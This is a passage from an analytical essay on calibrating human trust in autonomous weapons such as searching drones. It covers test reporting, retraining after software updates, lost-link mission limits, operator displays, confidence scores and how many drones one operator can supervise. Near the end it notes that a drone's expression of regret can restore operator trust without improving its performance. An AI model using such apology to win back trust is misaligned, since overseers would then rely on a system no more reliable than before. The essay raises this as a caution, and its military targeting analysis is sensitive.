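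The cases are less useful for judging how much harm an autonomous weapon might do. Scharre calls this its damage potential, which depends on the task, the surroundings, and how long a person takes to correct a failure. The *Gettysburg* fired two missiles in about a minute, and the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report. People had to decide on each shot, and the ship did not fire on the third jet. A weapon that needed no such decision could have kept firing at that rate, launching about ten missiles in five minutes.

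Of the lessons from fielded weapons, the remedies apply least to weapons that use trained recognition networks. After the Tornado was shot down, investigators could identify the criteria that the aircraft had met and recommend narrower ones, because engineers had written those criteria down. If a trained network mistakes a farm trailer for a rocket launcher, there may be no such rule to narrow. Engineers can retrain it with more pictures of trailers, but they then have to test whether it still recognises launchers.

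An armed force also cannot count on a person to catch the error at the last moment. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. A drone operator who sees only the word "hostile" is in much the same position. Both can refuse to fire, but to have a good reason, they need information from a source other than the software they are checking, such as a camera image, a radio call to another unit, or a list of the aircraft that have not yet landed.

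## Before launch: testing, training and limits on the mission

The engineers who test a weapon usually know more about its failures than the people who launch it, as they did with the Patriot in 2003. Operators can calibrate their trust before a mission only if they receive test results in a form they can use and the mission resembles something the engineers tested.

### From test results to expectations

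Suppose testers fly the searching drone, which finds and attacks rocket launchers by itself, past 100 launchers and 100 harmless vehicles in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Launchers attacked | Harmless vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground, clear air | 95 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Among houses, clear air | 90 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Open ground, dust | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The drone makes the right choice in 515 of the 600 trials, or 86 percent, but its success rate ranges from 96.5 percent on open ground in clear air to 70 percent in dust. The average depends on how many trials the testers ran in each condition. If they had run twice as many in dust, the same drone would have averaged 82 percent.

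Operators can carry a one-page card of test results in the field, where a full database would be impractical. For each condition, the card could give the two rates in the table and the number of trials behind them. It should also list conditions that nobody has tested, such as netting. Otherwise, an operator might assume that a drone that copes with haze will also cope with netting.

A log of individual failures can show what the failures have in common, which the rates leave out. If 17 of the 20 harmless vehicles that the drone attacked in dust were farm trailers loaded with pipes, the operator can check the map for farms.

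### Testing against an enemy, and testing again

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires tests under realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also look for unplanned behaviour that emerges from the system. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" in the weapon but sets no figure. An under secretary oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and the standard of proof depends on the harm a mistaken attack could do. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but on paper the testing rules still apply.

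Tests against an active enemy produce a different kind of result from those in the table above. Imagine that a team playing the enemy gets a week with netting, trailers and a jammer, and by the end can fool the drone in 40 of 50 attempts. Operators need to know that a determined enemy could manage this within a week, but they should not expect the drone to fail 80 percent of the time, because on most days nobody will have prepared the ground so carefully. Adding the 50 attempts to the other 600 trials would give an average success rate of 81 percent, which describes neither situation. The card should instead record which trick worked, how long the team took to find it, and what it looks like from the air.

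Software updates can make the card wrong. Suppose an update improves the drone's vision in dust, so in those conditions it now attacks 80 of 100 launchers and only 10 of 100 harmless vehicles. On open ground in clear air, however, it now attacks six of 100 harmless vehicles instead of two. Its average accuracy rises from 86 to 90 percent. An operator who hears about the higher average will trust the drone more everywhere, including on open ground in clear air, where it is now three times as likely to attack a harmless vehicle.

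The directive requires new tests to check that changes of this kind have not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also identify any new "operating state", such as a new search mode, and test the weapon in it. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. For example, an update might let a drone that is flying home switch back to attacking. Both states may work exactly as before, but a soldier who walks out to collect the drone would now be in danger.

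An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside its approval. An enemy's new camouflage can therefore make a review necessary even if the software has not changed.

Repeating all 600 trials at 50 a day would take 12 days. If new software arrived every two weeks, the testers would barely finish before the next version. The directive encourages automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, and a simulator can run thousands of trials overnight. But the simulator includes only the dust and trailers that somebody has modelled. A sensible compromise would be to simulate every condition, then fly real trials in the conditions where the results changed and those in which the unit is about to fight.

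The rules on training are looser. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities, and must periodically review the training so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations, including those an enemy might exploit. The directive does not say how often to hold these reviews, and it does not expressly require operators to retrain after an update. A unit could therefore have properly tested software and operators who still expect it to behave like the previous version. A briefing on what changed, followed by a few questions about the affected conditions, would correct most of these outdated expectations and take perhaps an hour.

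The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would make each verification of an autonomous weapon valid for three years. On 10 June, a Senate committee approved provisions that largely match the bill's language, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Three years is a long time for software that changes every month, but the bill also calls for tests after each change. However, it would treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified too, so someone would have to decide how much a recognition network can change and still count as similar.

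### Training with failures and training with successes

Demonstrations for new operators tend to show the machine working, often without any intention to mislead. If a drone attacks 2 percent of harmless vehicles, about 36 percent of trainees who each watch it assess 50 harmless vehicles will see no mistakes (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36), so trainers have to stage a failure if they want everyone to see one.

In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested the value of exposing operators to automation failures during training. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated process plant with help from software that diagnosed faults. Some saw the software make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen failures later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, but their checks were still incomplete. The researchers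 concluded that such training reduces the risk of following bad advice but doesn't remove it.

Failure training can also lower trust too much. If 20 of the 50 examples in a course are failures, trainees may conclude that the drone fails 40 percent of the time and decide not to use it. Trainers can reduce this risk by giving the true failure rate separately and explaining the cause of each failure. A trainee who learns that dust hides the outline of a trailer can trust the drone less in dust and just as much in clear air. Without that explanation, watching 20 failures may lower the trainee's trust in all conditions.

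The experiment measured how carefully people checked the software while they worked with it. The operator of a drone beyond radio range cannot check anything, so failure training has to improve the decision to launch. Trainers could give operators a map, a weather forecast and the drone's card, ask whether they would launch it, and then show them what it did in trials under those conditions. Practising only button sequences would not teach crews how to make that decision.

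### Soldiers and pilots in the field

So far, field studies have shown more about how hard it is to measure trust than about how trust develops outside the laboratory.

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes US Army research with 114 soldiers on armed drones and four-legged robots. The research covered six events, including a tabletop wargame with 13 soldiers, a virtual battlefield with 26, three weeks of mock combat with 18, and live fire with 24. During the mock combat, 11 members of one platoon rated their trust in an armed drone before training, after it, and after missions at platoon and company level. Researchers stayed with the soldiers for a month and attached microphones and cameras to their uniforms.

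The team wrote a new questionnaire because existing ones came mostly from civilians or from young personnel with little experience of soldiering. Its questions compared the machine with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. The researchers then analyzed data from three events involving 67 soldiers, using factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. The questions fell into four groups. Three concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but, oddly, ran in the opposite direction from the rest of the model.

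Mezzacappa's team concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once. Sixty-seven people is also a small sample for such an analysis. But the first groups make sense for weapons. A soldier may reasonably believe that a drone will follow its plan and still not want to stand near it, and a single trust score would not show that difference.

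The live-fire event could have provided a real comparison of success and failure. Researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators could adjust its sights and finish a practice round. The researchers have not yet published trust scores. Because both types of machine failed, low trust in them would probably have been well calibrated.

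In an earlier trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, soldiers in modified armoured vehicles controlled armed robotic ones. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on 12 soldiers from one platoon, eight of whom operated the robotic vehicles or their guns. The four robotic-vehicle crews earned a qualifying score in 23 of 28 live-fire engagements, and the least experienced crew had most of the failures.

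The crews shot well but gave the robotic vehicles low ratings for trustworthiness. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 1.57 among operators and 3.50 among gunners, both below the midpoint. Despite substantial training, soldiers did many tasks by hand. Their reluctance to use the automation may have been sensible rather than a case of under-trust, because the vehicles had technical faults and could drive themselves only at limited speed. The good shooting is weak evidence that the automation deserved more use, since the crews did much of the work themselves.

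Gunners also gave the vehicles' autonomous capability a low rating of 2.00, although they had not used the self-driving function. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators' opinions influenced the gunners. A crew may therefore learn what to expect of a machine largely from its operator, which would make the operator's training more important and the operator's mistaken beliefs more harmful.

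Test crews can learn about a machine over a much longer period. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) drew on about 200 hours of Canadian tests between 2021 and 2023. The aircraft, a small two-seater, could fly itself from gate to gate, with a safety pilot aboard or supervising from the ground. Two pilots and three engineers later reviewed the cockpit videos and flight data, and estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control.

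The trust pilots needed in the software rose during take-off and was highest at landing, when a mistake would have been hardest to correct. Their trust grew slowly in cruising flight, where the software always flew more smoothly and precisely than they did. While taxiing, pilots sometimes took over only because the software drove too gently, so counting takeovers as distrust would have been misleading. In tests that shook the aircraft to measure its stability, pilots accepted larger movements from their own hands than from the software, although they knew the software had finer control.

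These estimates came from memory and video, sometimes years after the flights, and several of the researchers worked for Ribbit, the company developing the system. The study is better evidence for a changing threshold than for any particular level of trust. For a drone without a link, the operator's trust has to meet the highest threshold of the whole flight before launch, because the operator can't take over during the difficult part.

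DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed software for dogfights, tried to measure trust during flight. In tests the agency described in 2021, an evaluation pilot sat in the back of an L-29 jet trainer and managed a simulated air battle while software seemed to fly the aircraft. A safety pilot in front was carrying out the software's commands. Researchers recorded the evaluation pilot's physiological responses and how often they looked outside to check the flying. Glances are a useful measure because each one takes attention from the battle, though a pilot may also look out because of curiosity or nausea. In 2023 the software flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one, and the safety pilots aboard did not need to take over.

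The US Air Force now faces the same problem with its uncrewed fighter escorts, called collaborative combat aircraft. The first two prototypes began flying in August and October 2025. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has said that simulations and exercises will be key to operators' trust in them, according to a summary Defense News ran with Barrett (2026), *‘It’s not science fiction’*. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, adds that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. The Air Force does not appear to have published measurements of trust in the escorts, so experience with them is better evidence that such training is needed than that any particular method of training works.

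### When jamming or distance cuts the link

An operator with a working link can launch on provisional trust, watch what happens and call the drone back if dust blows in. Without a link, the operator has to consider before launch everything that might happen until the drone lands, explodes or runs out of power.

CSIS observes that most of today's drones fall from the sky or drift off course when they lose contact with their operators. Designers of more independent drones have to choose whether the drone will instead fly home, circle until the link returns, disarm itself and land, or carry on with the mission. If it flies home, an enemy can end the mission by jamming the link. If 70 out of 100 missions were jammed, only 30 would reach their targets. If the drone carries on, jamming alone won't stop it, but its operators can't easily stop it either while the link is down.

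A middle course is to let the drone finish an attack on a target that the operator chose before losing contact, and otherwise fly home. The Pentagon's 2012 policy required roughly this of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, forbidding them to select new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version omits that ban, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect.

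Autonomous weapons may continue selecting targets, but the Department of Defense requires them to complete their engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that fit the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must stop the engagement or get further input from an operator. A drone without a communications link cannot get that input, so it must stop the engagement.

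Limits on a mission work only if the drone can detect when it has reached them. "Stay away from civilians" is a poor limit for a machine that may not recognise them. "Attack nothing within 300 metres of a building on this map" is cruder, but the drone can apply it as long as it has its correct position and the map is up to date. False navigation signals could shift the permitted area, so a second limit should not depend on navigation. For example, a drone flying at 25 metres a second with ten minutes of battery can travel no more than 15 kilometres through still air, even if an enemy makes it miscalculate its position.

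The Senate bill would generally require personnel to monitor autonomous weapons consistently. It would make an unusual exception for a weapon without continuous monitoring if the secretary of defense found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days. This is a good comparison to require, because a supervised weapon with an overloaded operator may be more dangerous than a well-limited weapon with no operator. But the comparison is meaningful only for a specific use in specific conditions, so an average test score could not support it.

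### One mission, limit by limit

Rockets from a valley are hitting a river crossing. A commander believes the valley contains three launchers and about 50 harmless vehicles that look like them. The drone sent to search for the launchers will lose its link when it crosses the ridge, where enemy jamming begins. It carries more small bombs than it is likely to need and attacks everything it classifies as a launcher. As in the earlier examples, the commander considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a miss, so at least 90 percent of the drone's attacks must be right.

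The commander begins with the type of target. The order names rocket launchers because the trials covered them. Adding "other military vehicles" would let the drone attack more targets, but the card has no figures for them.

Area makes the largest difference. Most of the valley has houses, and in trials among houses the drone attacked 90 percent of launchers and 8 percent of harmless vehicles. At the northern end, two launchers and only four similar vehicles are on open ground. The commander also has to consider how long the situation will last, because farmers start work half an hour after dawn and one of the launchers will probably have moved by then. The table gives the expected numbers for each case, based on the trial results.

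| Mission | Launchers present | Harmless vehicles | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole valley, clear air | 3 | 50 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Northern end, first half hour, clear air | 2 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.08 | 96% |
| Northern end, after farmers arrive, clear air | 1 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 80% |
| Northern end, first half hour, dust | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 60% |

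Only the second mission meets the commander's standard. If a missed launcher counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful strike as nine, this mission results in about 1.8 units. Staying at home results in three, because all the launchers survive. Searching the whole valley destroys the most launchers but results in about 36 units.

The last limit covers lost contact. Ordering the drone to fly home when the link fails would end this mission at the ridge, so the commander allows it to continue. It must leave after half an hour, or sooner if its camera picture becomes less clear than in the clear-air trials or its navigation sources disagree.

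The rule about the camera matters because the forecast gives a one-in-five chance of dust. If the drone had no way to detect dust, it would make an average of 1.76 correct attacks and 0.22 wrong ones. The share of correct attacks would fall to just under 89 percent, so the commander should keep the drone on the ground. An operator with a link to the drone could launch it anyway and recall it if dust appeared.

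The test sample is also small. Two wrongful attacks in 100 trials suggest a rate of 2 percent, but by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, the true rate could be as high as about 6 percent. The launch is worthwhile only if the rate is below about 5.3 percent, so a cautious commander would ask for more trials, though only with harmless vehicles on open ground in clear air. If the drone attacked ten vehicles in 500 such trials in total, the upper bound would fall to about 3.4 percent. The 400 extra trials would take eight days at 50 a day.

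### What narrow limits buy, and what they cost

Limits on where a drone can operate can make it safer to rely on than a more reliable drone that covers a larger area. A drone that attacks 1 percent of the harmless vehicles it passes, and passes 50 per mission, will make one wrongful attack every two missions on average. A drone that attacks 5 percent, but is confined to an area where it passes only four, will make one every five missions. Its operator may still be unable to predict its route, but that does little harm inside the area. The operator can judge the risk by what the drone could reach, without predicting what it will do.

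Limits on the mission also make testing manageable, because testers can concentrate on the conditions in which the commander will let the drone fight. Ramos, who opposes giving machines lethal decisions in close ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. These places have few harmless objects that a weapon could mistake for a target.

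An enemy has every reason to avoid them. In the example, the limits leave one launcher untouched among the houses. If the other two crews notice that nothing attacks vehicles in the village, they will drive there too. The drone will then find no launchers at the northern end and may still attack a trailer, so the limits that once made it worth using will leave it with no benefit and a small risk. The commander needs fresh intelligence before each launch and some other way to attack launchers in the village. That may mean piloted drones, which CSIS says typically require three to six people for each one that hits a target.

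Under pressure, commanders may instead stretch the limits, especially if a drone has behaved well on narrow missions. Extending the search from half an hour to two hours takes one keystroke. However, a good record at the northern end doesn't show how the drone will behave near the village. The directive requires US combatant commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and operator training, which should rule out a longer search until someone has tested it.

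It is less clear who is responsible for what happens after the link is lost. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm hunting a tank formation that has scattered, and says it is uncertain whether or how the law could hold the commander who approved the original target responsible for later unlawful attacks. A written launch order would at least let investigators distinguish a bad estimate from a drone that exceeded its limits, if it records the permitted targets, area and time, the expected traffic, and the test results behind them.

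### Fielding sooner or waiting

Many officials think the Pentagon takes too long over such precautions. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the counter-drone task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" when the threat moves fast. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo the following month was meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

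The best argument for speed is that people learn how a machine behaves by using it. In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is fielding autonomous drones and learning from each engagement. In the valley, too, if the 2 percent error rate is right, expected harm rises by about 1.2 units each time the commander keeps the drone at home instead of sending it on the narrow mission.

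But experience produces knowledge only if somebody finds out what happened. A drone that explodes beyond radio range sends back no record of what it chose or why. Unless another aircraft films the attack or troops reach the site, its makers may learn little more than that it did not return. After a thousand such missions, a force could be more confident in the drone and still not know its error rate. Bondar and Mande's proposal avoids most of this problem, since they want the US military to experiment now in its own training areas and exercises, and to analyze each mission systematically afterward.

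The argument for waiting is that early mistakes can have serious consequences. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, warns in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that severely cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting the weapons. The Patriot, for example, was restricted after its mistaken shootdowns. But Steckler also warns that it may be too late to redesign doctrine and training once a major war begins, and recommends modernising tests and oversight rather than eliminating them.

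According to Barrett, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, told a conference that airmen must be able to trust their systems when a threat leaves them only seconds. Hiatt called the reliability of the company's kind of weapon "physics fact". That may be a good reason to trust the beam to stop a drone, but it doesn't help an airman identify whose drone it is.

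How long a force should wait before launch depends heavily on the mission. For the northern end of the valley, the commander needs eight more days of trials, and the case for going ahead after that is strong. For the village, the drone would have to become many times less likely to attack harmless vehicles. Neither eight days of testing nor a hundred successful missions over open ground would demonstrate that improvement.

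## During the mission: displays, intervention and recovery from error

Once a drone is in the air with a working link, its operator can see what it has found and stop it if necessary. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three means of controlling an autonomous weapon: limits on the weapon, such as its permitted types of target; limits on where people use it; and supervision during use. The limits depend on assumptions about the target area, and a supervisor can step in when those assumptions turn out to be wrong. To do that, the supervisor needs a display that shows the problem and a control that works in time.

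### What a display can show

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the best-known model of such displays in 2014. They adapted Mica Endsley's account of how people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving it, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Chen's model has three levels of transparency, which the searching drone from the earlier sections can illustrate.

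- Level 1 is what the machine is doing. The display shows that the drone is flying towards a launcher beside a house and has eight minutes of battery left.
- Level 2 is why. The launcher beside the house scored 75 points, even after losing 20 for the house, and another launcher in an open field scored 70.
- Level 3 is what the machine expects and how sure it is. The drone will hit the launcher in 40 seconds, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the target is something else.

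An operator who sees only the first level might assume that the drone failed to detect the house. The second level shows that the software detected it and chose the target anyway, which is perhaps a better reason to stop the attack.

US policy requires less than this. The Department of Defense directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that clearly indicates which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules correspond mostly to level 1. Another rule calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those personnel could be engineers at a depot rather than the operators. None of these rules expressly requires the operator's screen to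 show the drone's reasons, forecasts or uncertainty, or sets a time within which a stop order must take effect.

### Experiments on transparency

Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants managed a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software planner recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with the planner's reasoning added, and eight with information about uncertainty added as well. The planner's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

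As the displays became more transparent, participants chose better plans, trusted the planner more and found it more usable. Their workload and decision time did not increase, although some earlier studies had found that transparency increased both.

The rise in trust is harder to interpret than the rise in accuracy. The planner was wrong equally often at every level of transparency, so greater reliability doesn't explain why participants trusted it more. They may have under-trusted it with the basic display, or the fuller display may have made it seem more competent than it was. Their better choices show that they used the planner more effectively, but not that their higher trust ratings matched its reliability more closely.

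The task also suited explanations particularly well. If a planner recommends a route because it is the fastest, but the commander wants the vehicles to stay hidden, the operator can see what the planner left out. When dust obscures a drone's view, its operator may have no extra information of this kind. The explanation "long tubes on a flat chassis" fits both a rocket launcher and a trailer loaded with pipes, so it does not help the operator tell them apart.

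More information can even make people less careful. In another 2016 experiment, Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a simulated convoy while a route-planning program suggested changes. The program was right 66 percent of the time. Participants who saw its reasoning performed better and accepted fewer bad suggestions than those who saw none. But a third group, which received more detail, performed worse and accepted more bad suggestions than the group with moderate detail. The extra detail included how old each report was, and participants may not have known how to use that, since a report's age helps only someone who knows how quickly such reports go out of date.

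Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people were more likely to accept an AI system's answers when they saw its explanations, whether or not the answers were correct. The participants judged reviews and answered exam questions, so the size of the effect may be quite different for weapon operators. Still, the finding is a reason to test every display with wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

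Much of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (a different Chen), cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of which took place in a laboratory and had limited relevance to real conditions. Puscas considers dashboards that show part of an AI system's reasoning important for reducing trust problems, but finds that they add complexity and can compromise human control. Weapons with more functions tend to need more complicated interfaces, which operators need more training to use.

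A display can limit this burden by showing different information at different times. During a half-hour search, an operator has time to read why the drone ranks one launcher above another. In the last ten seconds before impact, the operator mainly needs the image, the time remaining and a stop control. A display that shows all three levels throughout the mission could do well in a planning experiment but still slow the operator down in those last seconds.

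### When a confidence score is worth showing

A confidence score is accurate if reports scored at 90 percent are right nine times in ten. Scores like this can help people make better decisions. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated encounters with ice, using an aid that advised them how to respond. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse an initial decision when they should.

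But people also need something useful to do when confidence is low. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in an AI model but did not improve the decisions they made with it. They suggested that people need enough knowledge that the model lacks to make up for its errors. Shaw's students had a similar difficulty, because knowing which drone was faulty did not tell them which of its labels were wrong.

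The bigger danger for weapons is a high score in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a recognition network knows three types of vehicle, launchers, trucks and tanks, and its camera picks up a trailer loaded with pipes. The network gives the trailer raw scores of 6 as a launcher, 2 as a truck and 1 as a tank. A standard formula turns these into percentages:

e^6 / (e^6 + e^2 + e^1) ≈ 403 / 414 ≈ 0.98.

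The screen then shows "launcher, 98 percent". The three percentages must add up to 100, so this network cannot output "none of these". The figure means only that the trailer looks much more like a launcher than like a truck or a tank.

Engineers can correct overconfidence in familiar conditions. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that many modern networks produce confidence scores that are too high, and that dividing the raw scores by a constant largely fixes this. If the constant is 2, the trailer's score falls to 82 percent. But engineers choose the constant using test pictures, and it may be wrong for other kinds of pictures. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that networks' confidence became less accurate as conditions moved further from the training data, even when it had been accurate on familiar data.

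A score can also become wrong when the picture is clear. If engineers adjusted the software for the road in the earlier example where half the vehicles were hostile, it may still show 95 percent on the quieter road, where a report has only a 68 percent chance of being right. An operator who applies the earlier 90 percent threshold would then let the drone strike when it should hold fire.

A display should therefore show where a score comes from. If the software has never been tested in dust, "no test data for these conditions" is more useful than a precise percentage. The display can show this message automatically only if the drone detects the dust, which it may do late or not at all. The operator should therefore be able to remove the score too, since they may learn of the dust sooner from a pilot in the area or a weather report.

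The same applies to the information around the target. The crew of the *Gettysburg* did not know that their identification equipment was failing, so a friendly aircraft that did not answer looked like an enemy. A display could show when each source last worked. For instance, it could show that no aircraft has answered an identification query for 20 minutes, although several friendly aircraft are known to be flying. That would not identify the next track, but it would warn the crew not to take a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

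### Ten seconds to impact

An excellent display is of little use if the operator cannot act on it in time. Suppose a drone sends an alert ten seconds before impact because people have appeared near its target. The link takes two seconds, one to deliver the picture and one to carry the order back. The operator needs three seconds to notice the alert and four to judge it, which leaves one second to press the button.

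These are averages, and an operator's time varies from one attempt to the next. If it follows a bell curve around seven seconds with a standard deviation of two seconds, the order will arrive too late about 31 percent of the time. Testers could truthfully report that operators respond in time on average, even though they fail to stop nearly one attack in three.

If a second drone sends an alert at the same moment, the operator might notice both but can judge only one at a time. The second judgment ends four seconds after the first, and the order reaches the second drone three seconds after it has hit its target. Better calibrated trust can help the operator choose which alert to look at, but the operator still won't have enough time to deal with both.

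For k alerts that arrive together, the warning time T must be at least

T = 2 + 3 + 4k = 5 + 4k seconds.

An obvious solution is for the drones to send their alerts earlier. The table shows what this would require if the drones fly at 50 metres a second and carry the 640-pixel camera from the earlier example.

| Alerts at the same moment | Warning needed | Distance from target | Length of a seven-metre truck in the picture |
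|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 seconds | 450 metres | 14 pixels |
| 2 | 13 seconds | 650 metres | 9 pixels |
| 4 | 21 seconds | 1,050 metres | 6 pixels |
| 8 | 37 seconds | 1,850 metres | 3 pixels |

With eight drones, the operator must judge the first trucks from images only about four pixels long, so an early alert gives the operator more time but a less detailed picture. A better camera would help, as would flying more slowly or circling before the final dive. But slower drones are easier to shoot down, and a longer approach gives the enemy more time to jam the link.

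The drone could be designed to break off an attack after an alert unless the operator confirms the strike. If the operator runs out of time, the result is then a missed strike instead of an unchecked one. A force that considers wrongful strikes much worse than missed ones should prefer this design, provided the alerts are reasonably good at picking out doubtful attacks. If the drone does not detect the people and so sends no alert, the operator has to discover the problem alone and will probably need more than three seconds to notice it.

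### One operator and many drones

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. They compare how long a machine can work alone with how long it then needs a person's attention. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called the resulting number "fan-out". In one common form, it is

fan-out = 1 + (time the machine can work alone / time it needs attention).

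If each drone works alone for ten minutes and then needs seven seconds of attention, the fan-out is 1 + 600/7, or about 87 drones. The calculation assumes that a machine can wait for attention, which is usually true of a warehouse robot but not of a diving drone.

Deadlines lower the limit considerably. With the times in the ten-second example, an alert that arrives less than three seconds after another one will get an answer too late. If each drone sends an alert at a random moment about once every ten minutes, the operator will miss roughly this many:

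| Drones | Alerts an hour | Share missed | Missed an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 4% | 3 |
| 20 | 120 | 9% | 11 |
| 40 | 240 | 18% | 43 |

Doubling the number of drones from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples the missed alerts, because there are twice as many alerts and each is twice as likely to coincide with another. These figures are optimistic because they assume the operator always responds at the average speed and never tires during an hour with 240 alerts.

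Alerts from real drones would often be less random. Drones with the same software may all send alerts when they reach the same dust cloud. Commanders may also want a swarm to arrive at once, since defenders then have less chance of shooting every drone down. If eight drones attack together and each gives ten seconds' warning, one operator can stop only one. The other seven are in effect unsupervised, even though the operator's screen has a stop button for each.

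An operator is "on the loop" in name only if a stop order would usually come too late for the attacks that need stopping. The directive defines a supervised weapon partly by whether operators can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, so a stop button alone should not be enough. An armed force could measure this in exercises by inserting false targets at unexpected moments, including several at once, and counting how many attacks the operator stops in time. If an operator supervising four drones stops 95 of 100 attacks on false targets, but only 55 when supervising twelve, supervision has become little more than a formality at twelve, even though the software and training are the same.

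Drones that wait for approval avoid part of the problem. If eight of the Altius drones that Just Security describes sent requests at once, seven would have to wait, but none would strike without approval. But if the operator clears the queue by approving each request in one second, the approvals no longer involve any judgment, and the operator has made the same mistake as a headquarters that assigns too many drones.

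*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ideal of close control is out of date. Many states and campaigners call for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The paper argues that this phrase assumes machines have little autonomy and people manage them in detail, which becomes less realistic as each person takes charge of more robots. It proposes "meaningful human command" instead, which draws on mission command, a philosophy in which leaders state their intent, set limits on risk and let subordinates decide how to achieve the result.

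Their description of the operator's position is reasonable, because nobody can closely control eight drones that all strike within ten seconds. But mission command works because a subordinate understands the purpose of an order and can depart from the plan to achieve it. A lieutenant with orders to protect a convoy would probably let a retreating launcher go, whereas the drone in the earlier example followed it and left the road uncovered. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

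Command is also no substitute for a stop order if a school bus drives up to the target after launch. Calling this "command" is more honest than claiming that an overloaded operator supervises every attack, but limits on the mission then matter more, because a commander who cannot correct eight drones in flight has to be satisfied before launch with what all eight might do.

### After the drone makes a mistake

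Suppose one of the drones, flying in dust, attacks a trailer loaded with pipes, and the operator sees the wreckage. The operator now has good reason to trust the drone less, at least in dust. What happens next can restore the operator's trust, correct the drone's fault, or do neither.

Acknowledging the mistake improves the drone's performance the least. In a 2021 experiment by Esther Kox and colleagues, participants played a game resembling a first-person shooter with an artificial teammate that failed to warn them of an approaching enemy. The teammate then offered an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the teammate expressed regret, and more strongly when it also gave an explanation. But an expression of regret doesn't indicate whether the teammate will detect the next enemy. If a drone used the same technique, its operator might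 trust it more even though it remained just as likely to attack trailers.

A bare admission of error, with no apology, can still be useful because operators do not always see the result of a strike. A brief message such as "target was probably not a launcher" gives them evidence they might otherwise lack.

A correct, specific explanation of an error can improve calibration. An operator who reads "The software confuses pipes with rocket tubes in dust" knows to be careful near farms and in dust, and can still rely on the drone over open ground in clear air. "A sensor error occurred" doesn't help the operator judge where to be careful. The drone's software may be unable to identify the cause of its mistake, in which case a confident explanation would be worse than none.

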